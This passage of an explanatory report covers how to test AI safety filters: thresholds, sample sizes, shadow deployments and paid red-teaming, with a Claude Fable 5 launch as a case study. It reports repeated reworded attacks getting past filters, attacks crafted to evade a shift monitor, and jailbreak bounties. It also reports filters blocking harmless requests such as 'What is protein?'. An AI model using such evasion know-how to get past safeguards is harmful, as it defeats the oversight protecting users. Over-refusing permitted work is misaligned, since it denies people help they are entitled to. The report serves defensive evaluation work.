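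An operator could run this rule by having people review every flagged prompt and treating the rest as benign, which nearly all of them are. The same approach doesn't work for missed attacks, because nobody reviews the prompts that pass. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the FPR could be zero for weeks and then far above the target for a day. Anyone who sends many harmless prompts that look like attacks can also push the threshold up for everybody.

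### Testing for lost accuracy without labels

A suitability filter checks whether a classifier is still accurate enough on new, unlabelled data. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) train a small model to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's decisions is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. They average these estimates separately over the original test data and a sample of new data. A statistical test then returns "suitable" if there is strong evidence that the new average is no more than a chosen margin below the old one, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

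A limit on the rate of wrong approvals can be guaranteed only if the size of any error in the estimates is known for both the old and the new data. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the error on a small labelled sample of the new data, without which the guarantee is lost, and correcting the margin. If the permitted loss is 5 points and the estimates are accurate on the old data but 4 points too high on the new, the corrected margin is 1 point.

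In about 29,000 tests on satellite images, the method never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. It also did well on toxic online comments, the task closest to a safety filter, but those tests used only comments from the original source.

Accuracy is a poor measure for a filter that looks for rare attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, so a filter could stop catching attacks entirely and still pass the test. Confident mistakes are also hard to detect, because when an attack gets the same low score as an ordinary question, the estimated chance that the filter was right will be high. Pouget and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover changes in prevalence or users who try to deceive it.

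### Lost ranking and deliberate attacks

None of these methods can restore a classifier's lost ability to rank attacks above benign prompts, so their guarantees can hold even when the filter is useless. In the earlier example of ranking collapse, a conformal threshold could still hold the FPR at 1%, but the filter would catch only about 3% of attacks. If an operator instead required a miss rate of at most 20%, Learn Then Test would, with enough data, certify a threshold that achieves it, but that threshold would flag about 63% of benign prompts.

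Attackers choose inputs that are likely to get through, which breaks the assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration set. If a certified filter misses 5% of attacks, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 40 versions gets at least one past the filter 87% of the time.

Jawad and colleagues simulated repeated attempts by sending up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks to filters based on GPT-4o-mini. With MIPROv2's instructions, 80% of the attacks had succeeded at least once after 40 attempts. With CRISP's instructions for a 10% target, at most 7% had succeeded after 100. Strictness probably explains much of the difference, because those CRISP instructions also blocked 42% of benign inputs. The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and the altered versions came from a fixed collection, so the test didn't include an attacker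 who learns from each refusal.

Attacks can also evade the alarm for shifts. Leong fed the DeBERTa monitor 22 attacks optimised to get past DeBERTa itself. The attacks received low scores, like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

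## How should a safety filter be tested before its threshold is trusted?

Before relying on a threshold, an operator needs to know how often the filter will make mistakes at that threshold on the inputs it will receive in use. Developers can find out by splitting their data carefully, fixing the threshold, testing it on unfamiliar and deliberately difficult prompts, and then running the filter on live traffic without acting on its decisions. The order matters because developers who change a filter after seeing its test results need new test data.

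### Splitting the data by origin

Randomly splitting data into sets for training, choosing settings and testing is not enough, because near-copies of a prompt can land in different sets, as shared photographs did in MSSBench. Prompts made from one template, translations of the same text and messages from one conversation should therefore stay in the same set.

*Gate AI* describes a way to find near-copies automatically. The software cuts each prompt into overlapping five-character strings. It then divides the number of distinct strings two prompts share by the number of distinct strings in both combined. If the result is about 0.8 or more, the prompts go into the same group, along with any prompts already grouped with either of them. A thorough paraphrase or a translation changes most of the strings, so this method misses it.

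Knowing who wrote each prompt also helps. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), none of whom had exchanges in the training data. People tend to reuse a trick that works, so new attacks by someone whose earlier attacks were in the training data could have been too easy to recognise.

### How many prompts a low error rate needs

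Suppose a filter flags none of n independent benign prompts. If its true FPR were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1%, developers need enough prompts to make a clean result unlikely at that rate:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If a filter raises no false alarms in n prompts, the upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts with no false alarms, and a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

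A test needs at least 3,000 benign examples to support a claim that the false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.1%, and at that size a filter must raise no false alarms to pass. Many good filters would fail, because even one with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would raise at least one false alarm 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the claim.

| False alarms allowed | Benign prompts needed, about | Chance that a filter with a true FPR of 0.05% passes |
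|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

Developers have to choose a row before the test. If they start with 3,000 prompts and keep adding more until the count looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Limits on missed attacks are usually looser, so testing them takes less data. For example, if the filter catches all of 59 independent attacks, developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of attacks of that kind.

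Related prompts count for less because the filter tends to treat them alike. If it passes one harmless question about household chemicals, it will probably pass nine rewordings of it, so the rewordings add little evidence. For n prompts in groups of m, survey statisticians estimate the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the filter's errors on two prompts from the same group. Take 3,000 prompts made from 300 templates, ten from each. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 545 independent prompts, and a test without false alarms supports a claim of only 0.55%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 300, and the claim weakens to 1%. Developers can't estimate ρ from a test in which nothing went wrong, so the cautious choice is to count templates instead of prompts.

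### One threshold, fixed in advance

Developers should choose a threshold on the validation data and publish it before running the test, along with the filter version and the error rates they would accept. Readers can then check that the reported results are for the threshold chosen before the test.

*Gate AI* tests a safety filter at a single threshold on 16 public benchmarks containing 12,111 prompts. The filter caught 95.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.0%. Its developers wrote the paper, chose the benchmarks and ranked their product first on eight of them, so the rankings deserve caution. Using a single threshold is still good practice because it exposes weak spots that tuning for each benchmark would hide. Resetting the threshold for each dataset raised the filter's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% on BIPIA and from 74.6% to 83.6% on ILION-Bench, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing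 structure. Some of these gains may be luck, since the developers reset each threshold on the same prompts they scored, and BIPIA supplied only 125.

The paper also measures how far the ideal threshold of each source departs from the common one. For each source s, the developers find the threshold θ_s that gives the target FPR on that source alone. With θ as the common threshold, they calculate

σ = standard deviation of (θ_s − θ)

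A small σ means that the sources need similar thresholds, but θ could still be wrong for all of them. If every source needed a threshold 0.2 above θ, σ would be zero, but the root-mean-square departure from θ would be 0.2. A source's departure matters only if prompts score between θ and that source's own threshold, so operators would learn more from each source's false positive rate (FPR) at θ.

It is unclear whether the developers froze their threshold before testing. One passage says they searched for it using predictions on the same held-out prompts that they used for the results, and another says it came from separate validation data. If the first is right, the search guaranteed that the measured FPR on those prompts would be at most 1%. The published figures imply that about 3,300 of the prompts were benign, so the measured 1.0% is about 33 false alarms. From sampling error alone, the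 true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.4%.

The developers split the data at random for their main results and grouped near-copies only for a comparison. They also trained the deployed filter further on internal data, so its error rates may differ from the published ones.

Like the threshold, other settings need to be chosen on data separate from the test set. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by a weighted average and chose the weights on the test set. This probably did little harm for their best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well.

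### Unfamiliar datasets and hard benign prompts

Testing on whole datasets that were not used for training or tuning shows how well a filter works on unfamiliar sources. The AUC of Fomin's probes fell by 0.084 on such sources. Developers should report the FPR and TPR on each withheld dataset at the frozen threshold.

Testing a filter on a dataset withheld from training may be too pessimistic, because a real operator trains on every available dataset and much of the live traffic will resemble one of them. Some of the apparent errors on the withheld dataset may also be disagreements about labels. But an ordinary split tests the filter only on familiar sources, and a filter that people try to evade will also receive inputs from new ones. Withholding one dataset can even be too optimistic if a similar one stays in training, as Fomin found with two sets of harmful requests. It makes sense to publish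 both results, one for familiar inputs and one for new sources. Developers can then train the final filter on all the datasets, but they must set its threshold again on prompts kept out of that training, because retraining changes the scores.

A test also needs hard benign prompts, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or an administrator's question about a security flaw, because they are too rare in general chat to affect the average FPR much. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the probe flagged more of the benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. Each group of hard prompts needs its own sample, with at least 300 independent prompts to support a claimed FPR of 1%.

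The test inputs should have the same form as the inputs the filter will check in use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, and any of these can trigger it. A test that used only isolated questions would miss errors on this other material. The test should also run on the complete system, because Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through.

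### A silent run on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the filter scores real conversations and records its decisions, but users see no effect. Anthropic ran one for the successor to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

The first version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic. For the successor, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of individual classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then ran the complete system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

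| System | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| 2025 system, as originally reported | 0.38% |
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% |

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved, because the rate fell by only about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the old design. Both the rebuilt system and the single classifier had thresholds set for 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. The WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude but didn't predict which system would refuse less. The live rates come from traffic to different models, which may explain part of the difference.

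A flag rate includes the harmful queries that the filter was right to flag, so it is not the same as an FPR. When harmful queries are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the FPR is at most slightly above 0.05%, and it could be lower. For example, if 0.02% of queries were harmful and the filter caught 90% of them, the FPR would be about 0.03%.

The flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks, and it is averaged over all users. If 1% of queries were about biology and every flag fell on those, the filter would be flagging 5% of biology queries.

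Live traffic lacks reliable labels, which is a serious objection to relying on a silent run, but reviewers can label a sample of the flagged queries. With a sample of 400, the estimated share of correct flags has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A second reviewer can show how often the labels are in doubt.

Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. If 0.02% of queries were harmful and the filter caught none of them, 3,000 randomly chosen queries that passed would contain 0.6 attacks on average, so reviewers would probably find nothing. Developers can review more of the queries that scored just below the threshold. They can also add known attacks to the silent run to measure how well the filter catches them, but new attacks need a different kind of test.

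### Measuring the effort an attack takes

A fixed set of attacks can't represent people who learn from each refusal. Gate AI acknowledges that its filter hasn't been tested against such attackers. Paid red-teaming comes closer because participants can change their approach, and it measures how much effort they needed to get past the filter.

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a single method that would make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. One method, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five of the questions, but none worked on all eight.

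On the rebuilt older system, participants had found 13 methods that worked on more than five questions, in 695,000 attempts. That rate is higher than on the new system, but it is only moderate evidence of an improvement. If the two systems were equally robust and each attempt had the same chance of success, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 methods on the new system. The researchers had also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the two tests.

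Red-teaming results depend on who attacks. No paid participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and considerable effort. A red-teaming report should therefore state the participants' hours, skills, tools and access to the system. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't made the filter worse. Ordinary users have no reason to adapt their behaviour to set off false alarms, so a measured FPR should stay valid longer than a measured TPR.

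### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model with unusually strong hacking and biology skills. If its filters flag a request about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the filters would sometimes flag harmless requests. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner.

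The 5% is a share of sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier shadow deployment. If each session has 20 requests, and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, 4.9% of sessions are affected. Like any flag rate, the 5% also includes correct detections and hides differences between users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests the switch rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

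The system card also reports that the model refused 0.01% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% on Anthropic's website. These figures don't measure the filters' false positive rate either. The tests ran with the switch to Opus active, so a prompt that Opus answered presumably didn't count as a refusal.

Users soon documented false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after the launch, though Fable later answered it normally. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the filters with standard cancer terminology.

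Whether these were errors depends on what the filter was supposed to detect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Flagging the protein question is a false positive if the filter is meant to detect dangerous requests, but correct if it is meant to detect biology. Developers have to decide what the filter should detect before they can measure its false positive rate.

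Complaints can prove that a kind of error exists, especially when other people can reproduce it, and they are a good source of hard benign prompts. They can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests passed without triggering the filter, and people are more likely to report an absurd refusal than a dull one. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% would give 100 users reason to complain in a million harmless sessions. IlSoftware.it contrasts the complaints with Anthropic's figure of 5%, but both could be accurate. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered the filter, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

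Users can also complain only about what they notice. At launch, one safeguard silently lowered the quality of answers that might help rivals build advanced language models, so users had no reliable way to recognise a false alarm. After protests, Anthropic replaced it within two days with a visible switch to Opus.

Anthropic's own records are a better source of evidence. The company keeps all traffic to Fable and similar models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, but some independent evaluators withheld their private test prompts because of this policy.

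Complaints don't show how many attacks a filter misses. Red-teaming can find such attacks, and the results for Fable were mixed. By June 5, participants in a public contest had spent roughly 1,000 hours without finding a method that worked on most or all of the hacking tasks. However, their target was Opus 4.8, which had a similar but not identical filter, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable's final filter and made partial progress towards such a method within days, though it described its results as interim.

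### New checks after every change

When a filter changes, its false alarms and missed attacks should both be measured again. On August 7, Anthropic announced that an updated biology filter had reduced switches to another model by about 85% in its own tests. The update changed more than the threshold, since Anthropic had also rewritten the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Fable still switches to another model for requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

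We can't tell how much the filter improved from the number of switches alone. Suppose 10 of every 100 earlier switches were for requests the filter should still catch. After an 85% reduction, 15 switches remain. If they include all 10 of those requests, false alarms have fallen from 90 to 5. If only 5 are included, false alarms have fallen to 10, and the filter now misses half of the requests it should catch. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a detection rate.

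A new model can also require a different safety margin. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1, with adjusted safeguards, on September 1. The new version lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. But because it is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider margin for its cybersecurity filter and expects the filter to keep blocking some harmless requests.

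If a filter includes a probe, developers need to test it again when the model changes, even if the users and topics stay the same, because a new model produces different activations. New languages, new groups of customers and new ways of reading files are also good reasons to repeat the test. A quick check can start with the old benign prompts and attacks, but developers also need fresh prompts because they may have tuned the filter to the old ones.

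Between tests, an operator can watch the flag rate. If the filter normally flags 0.05% of queries, a million independent queries should produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22. A jump to 600 is therefore very unlikely to happen by chance, and reviewers can read the flagged queries to see whether the filter or its users have changed.
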